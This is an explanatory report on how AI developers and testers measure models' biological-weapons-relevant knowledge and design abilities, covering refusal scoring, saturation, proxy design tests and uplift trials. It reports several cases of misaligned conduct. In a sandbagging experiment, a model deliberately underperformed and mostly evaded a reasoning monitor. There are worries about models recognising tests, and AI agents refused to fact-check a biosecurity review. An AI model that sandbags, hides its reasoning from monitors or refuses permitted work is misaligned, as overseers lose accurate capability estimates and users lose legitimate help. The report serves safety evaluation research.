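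Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions on the tacit knowledge test correctly, a score of 63.33%. Its refusal-adjusted score was 90%, equivalent to 54 correct answers. The difference comes from the 16 questions that Astra refused or only partly answered. It got six of the other 44 wrong.

Whether Astra reaches the 80% threshold of 48 correct answers depends on how refusals are counted. It is ten short if they count as wrong, and six above if they count as right. SecureBio prefers to exclude refused questions, which gives Astra a refusal-corrected score of 38 out of 44, or 86.4%, also above the threshold.

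To reach 48, Astra would have needed correct answers to at least ten of the 16 questions it refused. Guessing at random among the four options would have added about four, for a total of 42, or 70%. If it had done as well on those questions as on the other 44, it would have added about 14, for a total of 52, or 87%. The second estimate seems closer, since Astra evidently knows a lot about the subject, but the questions it refused may have been harder than the ones it answered. The test is also small, so a score of 38 out of 44 is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 73% to 94%, a range that includes the threshold.

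The same calculation is possible for the other tests. The last column below is the original score divided by the share of questions that Astra answered.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as correct | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | 60.2% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | 43.1% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | 86.4% |
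| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | 57.0% |

Only the tacit knowledge result changes sides. Astra passes the virology test and TroubleshootingBench, and fails ProtocolQA, whichever method is used.

Because refusals count as correct in the adjusted score, a model that refused everything would score 100%. Training the next model to refuse more often can therefore raise the score without any change in ability. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training.

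Leaving refusals out can also make scores unreliable when there are many of them. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets eight of the other ten right. Its score is 8% if refusals count as wrong, 98% if they count as right, and 80% if they are left out. None of these is a good estimate of its ability. In an earlier round of testing, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on its pathogen and molecular biology tests. Both had higher refusal-corrected scores than the newer model that SecureBio was assessing, which may be because they knew more or because the questions they answered were easier.

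The AI systems that grade open answers can also refuse. In the UK AI Security Institute's *LABBench2* evaluation of GPT-5.2, another company's model did some of the grading and declined to grade nine of 168 answers about scientific literature. The Institute excluded those nine. GPT-5.2 itself declined to answer about 40% of a 14-question set on cloning, which lowered its score. Five or six refusals are enough to make the score on such a small set nearly useless.

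A refusal is weak evidence that a model has dangerous knowledge. While preparing *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), a review of hundreds of papers, the data scientist Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia asked AI agents to check the draft's facts and statistics against its sources. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner eventually did the checking by hand.

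The best solution is to put the questions to a helpful-only model, an unreleased version without the usual refusals. OpenAI did this for its tests of the Critical threshold, in areas where it had deliberately trained Astra to refuse. Reporting a helpful-only model's results on the tacit knowledge test too would replace a guess about 16 questions with actual answers.

### SecureBio's tests of the same models

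SecureBio ran its own tests on GPT-6 Astra before release. OpenAI reports that the model scored 57.8% on the VCT with refusals excluded, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. OpenAI's own results on the same test come to 60.2% when refusals are excluded. The two organisations may have used different versions and settings, which could explain the 2.4-point gap.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, scored about 61% on the VCT, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio tested four variants of the new model, which share the same underlying version but have different safeguards, and their scores ranged from about 59% to 62%. The improvement over GPT-6 Astra was therefore about as large as the spread among the variants. All four scored far above the experts' average.

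Progress was faster earlier. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each of eight tests ten times. The best score on the text-only VCT questions rose more than fourfold over that period. On the full test, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on the same questions. The score has since risen by about 17 points, and there is now little doubt that models can beat experts on this test.

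SecureBio has three other private question tests, which cover abilities that matter for misuse beyond textbook knowledge. They are the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) and World-Class Biology (WCB), which asks for written answers about niche subjects that only a handful of specialists in the world know well. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any human expert on all of the organization's question tests.

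Newer models have not improved on every test. On WCB, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68%, nine points more than GPT-5.5, but GPT-6 Astra scored only 61.6%. On HPCT, Sol and Astra scored almost the same, at 66.5% and 65.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra then did slightly better on HPCT and worse on MBCT and WCB. SecureBio concluded that the model remained highly capable but was not a distinct step up in biology.

These mixed results are a good reason not to rely on a single test. A developer that looked only at WCB would think its models were getting worse, even though their VCT scores improved steadily. The scores also leave out refused questions, so they measure what the models know rather than what an ordinary user could get from them with the safeguards on.

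### The tests that Anthropic and Google use

Anthropic also uses the VCT, which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists among the tests for CB-1. CB-1 is the company's threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns the much rarer expertise needed for novel threats, and Anthropic uses design tasks to test for it. The June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports the two groups of tests separately.

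Question-based tests now carry less weight in Anthropic's decisions. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the company already treats several models, including Mythos 5.1, as having the abilities that CB-1 describes. Another high score on virology troubleshooting would not have changed the safeguards, so the assessment concentrated on whether the model could replace expert researchers or significantly speed them up.

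Google has also used the VCT. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM, a checklist of the details that developers should publish about such tests, to compare reports on three models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports included some version of the VCT but gave different details about it. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) groups biological threats with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones in a single risk domain.

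The VCT is the closest thing the companies have to a common benchmark, but their published scores are hard to compare. Companies may use only the text questions or the full set with images, treat refusals differently, or allow the model more time and tools. Comparing results from a single tester is safer. In SecureBio's chart of VCT scores, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are together at the top.

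### Saturation, leaks and shortcuts

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated". OpenAI thinks its tacit knowledge test may be saturated and that TroubleshootingBench may be getting close. It is considering retiring both, which would remove two of the three tests that put Astra above the threshold.

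TroubleshootingBench can be nearly saturated even though Astra scored only 48.44%, or 63.46% after adjustment, because the highest achievable score on a test is often well below 100%. Some questions have a wrong answer key, and some failed experiments have several sensible explanations when the question writer accepted only one. If 30% of the questions had these flaws, a perfect troubleshooter might score little more than 70%. A developer can check for such flaws by asking experts to review the questions that every strong model gets wrong.

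A test can also stop being useful for a decision before it is saturated. Once a model is well above the threshold for High, a better score does not change that rating, and these tests were not built to detect Critical. They remain useful for smaller models, which might still fall below the threshold. OpenAI was still using TroubleshootingBench eight weeks after the Astra release, when its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) listed the benchmark with ProtocolQA and the virology test.

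A model's score can overstate its ability if the test questions or their answers are on the internet, because the model may have seen them in training. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI found signs of something similar in one of Astra's cybersecurity tests. Astra failed to exploit the known software flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to complete the task.

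In biology, a test can be compromised even if its questions haven't leaked. ProtocolQA uses published procedures with errors added, so a model that remembers the original could find the error by comparing the two, without understanding why the step matters. TroubleshootingBench therefore alters several steps of any published procedure it uses. OpenAI has never published its tacit knowledge questions, which helps prevent leaks but also means outsiders can't check whether the questions are good or the answers are right.

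Relative to experts, Astra did worst on the published procedures, where contamination should have helped it most. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain most of Astra's success, though this doesn't rule out leaks on individual questions.

A model can sometimes find the right answer on a multiple-choice test without knowing the biology. Question writers tend to make the correct option longer or more carefully qualified, and some wrong options are implausible enough to rule out without specialist knowledge. Details of the test software can also give answers away. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, some interim versions of a model worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a variable.

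SecureBio made a second version of the VCT that is harder to pass using such shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the new version, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. If the models had relied heavily on shortcuts that the new version removed, their scores should have dropped. These stable scores are some of the best evidence that high VCT scores reflect real knowledge of virology.

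A newer worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A drop of that size would have taken Astra's original TroubleshootingBench score below the threshold. OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection and had a monitor read their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

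The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not that it did so in the biology tests. Its scores there were mostly high, and sandbagging lowers scores, so it could hardly have produced a false alarm. The risk is greater for the tests Astra failed, because a low score could hide a capability and OpenAI acknowledges that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging.

### From a score to real-world risk

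A developer could not estimate real-world risk from a test of knowledge alone, even a perfect one. Turner's review is mainly about the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and that risk. Turner has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years and reviewed evidence including question tests, trials with people and studies of screening by DNA suppliers.

In the earlier formula N × p × S, a troubleshooting score bears mainly on p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and only on the parts of p that depend on information. It doesn't measure how many people would try, or whether they could obtain materials and keep a project secret. There is also no known way to convert scores into probabilities, so nobody knows whether a rise from 58% to 61% on the VCT increases a novice's chance of success by a tenth, by a hundredth or not at all.

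The comparison with experts also differs from the one in OpenAI's threshold, which concerns what a novice could do with the model but not with the tools of 2021. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that existing tests focus almost entirely on right answers and neglect uplift over traditional sources of information. A model could answer every question correctly and still add little if a search engine would have found the same answers. This objection applies less to VCT questions, because the experts did poorly on them even with internet access.

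Ackerman and colleagues also object that a collection of separate questions misses the links between the stages of an attack, and that some important stages are not biological. Tests rarely distinguish between attackers of different ability. Many also avoid the most notorious biological agents for safety reasons, although a model may know more or less about those than about the harmless substitutes. They propose a set of 1,010 open-ended prompts arranged around the stages of an attack, with human experts judging the answers. This covers more of the problem, but the experts are still estimating how useful the text would be, without measuring how anyone performs when using it.

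The gap between answering questions and doing the task is widest in ordinary laboratory work. Whoever writes a test question has already chosen the relevant details, left out most of the distractions and made sure that there is an answer. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, OpenAI acknowledges that existing tests built around images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations. Its new test, BioBasicsBench, gives models raw experimental data from 100 routine tasks. Less of the material is selected in advance, but a person still has to run the experiment and collect the data.

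OpenAI notes that further wet-lab studies might eventually change Astra's classification, so the High label does not establish that novices can already do dangerous things with the model.

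## Testing biological design and multistep work

The troubleshooting tests are of little use for judging whether a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, which covers models that can help experts develop novel threats or complete the full engineering cycle alone. Experts can already troubleshoot, and novel threats have no established procedures to test against. Developers therefore also give models design problems, which involve predicting the effects of biological alterations, and long projects to complete alone.

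### Harmless stand-ins

Developers test models on tasks that seem to need the same skills as designing something dangerous but have harmless answers. The most direct test would be to ask a model for a dangerous design, but the only sure way to find out whether it worked would be to build it, and even an unbuilt design could leak.

OpenAI bases its proxy tests on laboratory experiments. The model predicts results it has not seen, and OpenAI compares the predictions with the actual results. The data for three of the four current tests are unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

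The test closest to a real threat concerns how viruses enter cells, but it is still some way from one. An academic group had already done the experiment at the appropriate biosafety level, using stand-in viruses that could not produce infectious offspring. The experiment measured what existing proteins do and introduced no new mutations. OpenAI acknowledges that both the experiment and the prediction task are less relevant to threats than the design problem they represent.

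Using harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones makes the tests safe to run but the results hard to interpret. Nobody knows how closely a model's skill at the harmless task matches its skill at the dangerous one, and measuring that would require running the dangerous test too.

The stand-ins also test prediction more than design. OpenAI argues that this makes a low score more informative, because a model that fails a narrow prediction task is unlikely to manage open-ended design. That is reasonable up to a point, but a designer needs only a few designs that work, not accurate predictions for every possible variant. If each design has a 10% chance of working, a laboratory that makes 20 has an 88% chance of at least one success. In OpenAI's protein-design demonstration, about one design in nine showed evidence of binding, which was enough for a success against every target. A model with mediocre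 accuracy across a whole dataset could still be useful to someone who can afford to test its best guesses.

Finally, the tests measure what the model does without an expert, but the Critical threshold concerns what an expert could do with it. The model would add little if the expert already had specialist software that predicts better. But if the expert supplied the judgement that the model lacks, the two together might do much better than either alone.

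### The four tests for OpenAI's Critical threshold

Before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had three tests of biological design. It kept one, retired two and added three. It reports separate scores for Astra and a helpful-only model on the three new tests.

| Test | Measure | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral-vector packaging | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 | – |
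| SHP2 protein function | Mean R² | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cell-entry ranking | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid evolution | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

None of the scores reaches its threshold, but the four measures are so different that it is hard to tell from the table how far each score falls short.

The packaging test comes from Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied sequences for GPT-Rosalind's launch. Gene therapists use modified viruses, called viral vectors, to carry DNA into a patient's cells. A change to the vector's outer shell can stop it from packaging that DNA properly, so a model that could predict which changes work would save a lot of trial and error. OpenAI treats the test as a stand-in for some dual-use design abilities.

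The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the model's ranking of the variants with their true order. A score of 1 means the orders match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's predicted and true ranks. If a model ranks five items correctly except that it swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, four items are each one place out, so Σd² is 4 and the score is 0.8.

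If the scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a rank correlation of 0.528 means that Astra puts about 68% of pairs of variants in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The threshold of 0.600 corresponds to about 71%, and the 0.288 that OpenAI reports for a simple baseline program corresponds to about 60%. Astra is therefore much closer to the threshold than to the baseline. The shortfall is probably not due to chance, because the test has 1,100 variants and chance would usually move the correlation by less than 0.05. Astra shows no sign of improvement on this test over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529.

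One test uses variants of SHP2, a well-studied human protein, that each have a single change. The model receives laboratory results for about half of the variants and predicts the results for the rest. OpenAI kept well-studied variants out of the half to be predicted because the model's training data could have covered them. Some variants are surprisingly active, and OpenAI thinks predicting this would take advanced biological understanding.

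R² measures how much better the model predicts than a baseline that always predicts the average. It equals 1 minus the model's total squared error divided by the baseline's. Perfect predictions score 1, the baseline scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Astra's R² of 0.40 means its squared error is 60% of the baseline's. The square root of that ratio gives its typical error, which is about 77% of the baseline's. At the threshold of 0.60, its typical error would be about 63% of the baseline's.

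OpenAI averages R² over three sets of measurements, which can hide uneven performance. A model that scored 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10 would also average 0.40, despite being well above 0.60 on one set. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.30, so Astra improved most clearly on this test.

In the cell-entry test, the model predicts and ranks unpublished measurements of how readily viruses get into cells. Such predictions could help researchers decide which experiments to do first, but OpenAI also considers the ability potentially relevant to threats. The composite score is hard to interpret in practical terms because the system card does not explain how the score combines its parts. Sol scored 0.43, Astra 0.42 and the helpful-only model 0.45, all far below 0.75.

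The phage–plasmid test measures how well a model predicts evolution. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and plasmids are small loops of DNA that bacteria carry. In an unpublished experiment, researchers let the two evolve together for 30 days and sequenced them daily. The model receives the sequences up to a given day and estimates how likely each possible mutation is to appear later. These viruses don't infect people, but OpenAI thinks more advanced versions of this ability could be relevant to designing pathogens.

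Negative log-likelihood penalises a model for assigning a low probability to a mutation that then appears. If the model assigned the mutation probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for 1 in 100 and 9.2 for 1 in 10,000. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over the mutations, the threshold of 9.40 corresponds to giving a typical observed mutation a probability of about 1 in 12,000. The helpful-only model's 12.58 corresponds to about 1 in 290,000, and Astra's 13.13 to about 1 in 500,000.

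These odds could be better than they sound, because there may be a very large number of possible mutations. A forecaster who spread the probability evenly over *N* candidates would score ln *N*, so the same score can be good or bad depending on *N*. The measure also penalizes overconfidence heavily. One mutation that the model rated practically impossible can worsen the score by more than several good forecasts improve it. A poor score could therefore come from a model that identifies the likely mutations but assigns too little probability to the rest.

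Refusals probably did not cause Astra's low scores. If they had, the helpful-only model, which had its refusals removed, should have scored substantially higher. Instead, it did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on SHP2.

### Thresholds based on expert opinion

For the High threshold, OpenAI mostly had experts take the tests and used a score near the top of their range. It had no such baseline for Critical. OpenAI says setting a threshold is "difficult" for each of the three new tests, and it calls all four thresholds preliminary. It based the packaging threshold on guidance from internal and external experts, and the other three on internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts.

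The sample of 14 experts is small, but surveying more might not help much. If their suggested thresholds for SHP2 had a standard deviation of 0.15, the average would be uncertain by about 0.09 either way, less than half the gap between Astra's score and the threshold. A more serious problem is that the experts had to judge how a score on a harmless protein relates to the ability to create a new threat, which nobody has measured. If experts in general are too relaxed or too worried about this, a larger survey would reduce the uncertainty in the average without correcting the error.

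The thresholds also don't show what experts can already do. A model that scores 0.60 on the packaging test gives little to specialists who score 0.70 with existing software, but it could be a real help if they score 0.40. OpenAI could measure how much the model helps by having some specialists take the tests with their usual software and others with both that software and the model.

The phage–plasmid threshold has a firmer basis than the others because it also draws on a simple statistical method that uses patterns from other runs of the experiment. But the model appears to receive only the run it is predicting. If so, a model could fall short of the threshold partly because it had less information, and the comparison would understate its ability.

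OpenAI is working with outside specialists to refine the tests, update the data and cover more kinds of risk, and it expects to change both its methods and its thresholds. It makes sense to keep thresholds open to revision when the evidence is so thin, but this also allows a company to raise a threshold just as a model approaches it. Publishing each new model's results against both the old and new thresholds would let readers see if this happened.

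### Why OpenAI retired two tests

The history of the retired tests is a good reason to treat the new ones cautiously. OpenAI had relied on both retired tests for earlier judgements about Critical capability, and their thresholds came from a survey of 20 experts and its own specialists.

In the protein-binding test, the model had to pick out which of five similar proteins would attach to a target. Only one ever did, but the model was not supposed to know how many would. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that a variable name containing the words "single" and "true" revealed this number.

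This clue made guessing much easier. There are 31 ways to choose one or more proteins from five, so if only the exact answer counted, a random guess among them would be right about 3% of the time. A model that knew exactly one protein was correct could guess at random and be right 20% of the time, which is two-thirds of the 30% threshold, without any knowledge of proteins.

Astra and the helpful-only model both scored 0.0%, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. A score of zero is strange, because a model that named one protein at random each time would almost certainly get some right. Even over just 40 problems, its chance of getting none would be about 1 in 7,500. Astra may have been naming several proteins, or none, instead of one. If so, its score would reflect how it answered more than its knowledge of binding.

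The other retired test had a flaw that was easier to foresee. The model designed DNA sequences to bind strongly to certain proteins that control genes, and a computer program estimated how well each would bind. OpenAI compared them with designs from Ledidi, a free design program, and set the threshold at beating Ledidi 90% of the time. Astra won 62 of 550 comparisons (11.27%), slightly worse than Sol's 13.7%.

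No one tested those sequences in a laboratory. The scoring program makes mistakes, so a sequence could score well because it binds or because it exploits an error in the program. OpenAI expects that as models improve, it will become harder to tell real biological skill from exploiting the program's errors, so it now prefers tests based on laboratory results.

Both flaws could have made a model look more capable than it was, which is the safer kind of error in a risk test. But something as trivial as a variable name caused the flaw in the protein-binding test, and a final score would not have revealed it. OpenAI noticed it only by reading what the models had written while working.

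### Rebuilding published tools

The design tests mostly involve one well-defined prediction problem with the data supplied. Real research takes many steps, and the researcher has to decide what they are. SecureBio's ReproBAIT is closer to real research. An AI agent receives scientific papers describing a biological AI tool and has to build a working version by itself. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's published performance.

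OpenAI reports that, across the same six tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69% of published performance and the helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83%. For the helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio reports scores from 77.9% to 106.6% across tasks. A score above 100% means the rebuilt tool worked better than the original.

The 83% is an overall figure and the newer result is a range, so they aren't directly comparable. But if GPT-6.2 did the same six tasks, its average was between 82.7% and 101.8%. The lower figure assumes five tasks were at the bottom of the range and one at the top. At worst, then, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6, and it may have done much better.

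These results are the strongest evidence of growing ability in this section. To rebuild a tool, an agent has to interpret an incomplete description, write and debug the code, train the model and notice when the results are wrong. The score comes from running the finished tool, so a plausible explanation earns no credit. The main reservation is that the papers are public, so an agent may have seen the original code in training and be partly recalling it.

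ReproBAIT also matters to people who build biological tools. Some might publish a paper but keep the code private because they worry about misuse. If an agent can rebuild most of the tool from the paper, this offers less protection than it used to, though the agent would still need computing power and suitable data.

SecureBio also gave models a protein-design task with limits on time and computing. OpenAI reports that the two versions of GPT-6 Astra SecureBio tested were the first models to produce "designable" proteins within those limits. A protein is designable, roughly, if some chain of amino acids should fold into the intended shape. This is a computer-based judgement, and the protein might still fail to fold or have no function when tested in a wet lab.

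### Deciding what to do next

An agent that can follow a published paper may still be bad at choosing its own next step. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from LABBench2, tests this with 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. The agent receives the records that a laboratory had at the time and must commit to the next experiment. Graders check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

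GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three agents met between 18% and 30%. Each agent tried each task only once, and the 95% interval for Astra runs from 34% to 48%. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. Some of the missed criteria may reflect reasonable disagreement, because the laboratory's decision was not necessarily the best one.

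Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had failed to recognise that it mattered. This is reassuring about an agent working alone or with a novice who wouldn't know what hint to give, but less so about one working with an expert, who could easily supply the hint. OpenAI's Critical threshold is mainly about experts.

OpenAI has begun to test similar abilities. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) highlights several tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that were new to him. In one, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. Seven academics provided 21 results that they had not yet made public. A model that was good at this could help researchers avoid wasting time on ideas that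 won't work.

With 21 results, Bio-Probe can detect only large differences in ability. If a model predicted 14 of 21 correctly, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 83%, which includes the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A model could also score well by always answering "probably" if most of the hypotheses turned out to be right.

In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops a new way to solve a prediction problem in computational biology, and OpenAI grades the method's accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI includes the benchmark because scientific creativity might lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody thought to test for. Separate grades make sense because neither an unusual method that fails nor a standard one that works is remarkable. Accuracy is easy to check against held-out results, but novelty is harder to judge because graders can miss an obscure earlier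 paper or mistake needless complexity for originality.

OpenAI describes both tests as exploratory. They cover the creative part of research, which the four design tests mostly leave out.

### A simulated laboratory

OpenAI's four design tests also don't cover the other way a model could reach Critical, which is by completing the whole cycle without human intervention when given the right equipment. A model could predict protein function poorly and still be able to run a laboratory using designs from elsewhere.

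Sequitur Research tested this more directly. According to the system card, as quoted by Turner, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and plan how to check the results. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate the simulated instruments, handle samples, interpret the data and recover from mistakes, with no further guidance once a run began.

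Recovery matters because small mistakes add up over a long project. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step project with no uncorrected errors only 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, that rises to 61%. A test made of separate questions would barely detect this difference, since the model would fail 1% of the steps without repairs and 0.5% with them.

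The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few people outside governments, companies and universities could use. It also contained only the problems that its designers thought to include. In a real laboratory, labels fall off and machines drift out of adjustment, often without anyone noticing. Success in simulation would therefore be weaker evidence than success with real equipment.

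Failure would be easier to interpret than success, because a model that couldn't finish the work with ideal equipment and no surprises would be unlikely to manage it in a real laboratory. But recording only success or failure would leave out much of what the exercise could reveal, such as which steps the model needed help with. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for how much of the workflow a model would have to complete to cause concern, so the simulation can inform the company's judgement about whether a model has reached the Critical level but cannot trigger a particular response.

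### Coming up with new threats

OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra would produce sensitive, non-public ideas about biological threats. The experts worked in a secure setting and posed as a non-specialist at an early stage of looking for ideas.

Turner quotes the experts' conclusion that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The experts judged that it struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios.

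This fits with the LabBench finding that models have knowledge they fail to apply. A numerical test could hardly provide this kind of evidence, because only an expert can tell whether an unfamiliar idea is dangerous, impossible or already well known. But this was a pilot in which two people judged a single model. They also played someone without specialist knowledge, who gives the model little to work with, whereas the Critical threshold concerns an expert who could guide the model and discard its bad ideas. Their verdict is therefore better evidence of whether the model would inspire a beginner than of how much it could help a specialist.

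OpenAI did not publish the details, saying they might draw attention to harmful ideas. That is a good reason, but outsiders have to rely on the experts' summary. As a compromise, a second pair of experts could repeat the exercise in the same secure setting and publish only whether they agreed.

### How much a low score can rule out

OpenAI describes its results as only a lower bound, so a score below a threshold does not prove that a model lacks the ability. Different prompts, longer runs, better supporting software or further training might all raise the score.

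On a test where higher is better, a score above the threshold shows that the model can reach it. A score below the threshold rules this out only if the largest possible gain from better methods would still leave the score below it. OpenAI publishes both the measured score and the threshold, so the argument is mostly about how far the score could rise with better methods.

If we use the higher score where there are two, *g* would have to be at least 0.072 on the packaging test (an improvement of about 14%), 0.20 on SHP2 (a half) and 0.30 on the cell-entry test (two-thirds). On the phage–plasmid test, the model would have to assign about 24 times as much probability to the mutations that appeared. The packaging result is the least reassuring, since a modest improvement would overturn it. The cell-entry result is more reassuring, provided that its threshold is roughly right.

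The size of *g* also depends on who uses the model. A member of the public can rewrite a prompt or let the model work for longer. An expert can supply hints and check the answers. Someone who has stolen the weights can retrain the model on specialist data, which may help much more. A low score that is good evidence of what ordinary users can do with the model could therefore be poor evidence of what a state could do with it.

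A model might also underperform on purpose. GPT-6 Astra could do this when told to, and it usually went undetected when also told to hide it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, sees a small net improvement on the Critical-level tests but worries that GPT-6.2 Astra may have recognised them as tests or underperformed deliberately. Mowshowitz thinks the model probably doesn't deserve the Critical label but isn't confident of this. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. This is a reason to be suspicious of every low score, but it isn't evidence that the model deliberately underperformed on these particular tests.

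Developers could estimate *g* better than by repeating the same test if they trained a copy of the model on similar harmless data, gave it the best available software, let experts work with it, and measured how far the score rose. Training would also make deliberate underperformance harder, because it rewards the model for performing as well as it can. If the score barely rose, a result below the threshold would be much stronger evidence that the model lacked the ability.

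## Measuring whether people do better with a model's help

Researchers use randomised trials to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't, for example by being keener on technology or less confident. Testing the model alone cannot measure uplift, because uplift also depends on what people do with the model's answers.

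### Designing an uplift trial

The threat model determines whom a trial should recruit. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, so a trial meant to inform it should exclude people with much laboratory experience. The volunteers still may not resemble the people in the threat model, because those who can spend every weekday in a laboratory for two months are often students, who may learn faster than most novices.

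The control group usually gets the internet without AI. Researchers have to block chatbots and the AI-written summaries in search results, and stop participants from asking other people for help. If some of the control group use a chatbot anyway, the trial will understate uplift.

Researchers also have to define success before they see the results, or they could pick whichever measure gives the answer they want. For this reason, they often register their plan publicly in advance. A strict measure, such as whether a person finishes a whole sequence of tasks, most closely reflects the threat, but few novices will meet it. A looser measure, such as how many steps a person completes, gives more data, but it is less clear how an extra step affects risk.

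Strict measures of success can hide a real effect. If a model doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial with 75 people in each group should produce about four successes without the model and seven or eight with it. Chance alone often produces a gap that small, so the researchers would probably find no statistically significant difference.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate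 so that nobody could combine them into anything dangerous.

The study randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums but not post questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before being assigned to a group. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

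The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the model group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The table gives the success rate for each task. The ratio is the model group's rate divided by the internet group's, and the 95% interval is roughly the range of ratios that fit the data.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
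|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary skill | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Third task (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Fourth task (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Fifth task | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The model group did better on four of the five tasks. The difference came closest to significance in cell culture, where the model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell-culture difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. That comparison is a little weaker than the main one, because attendance came after random assignment and the models could have affected it.

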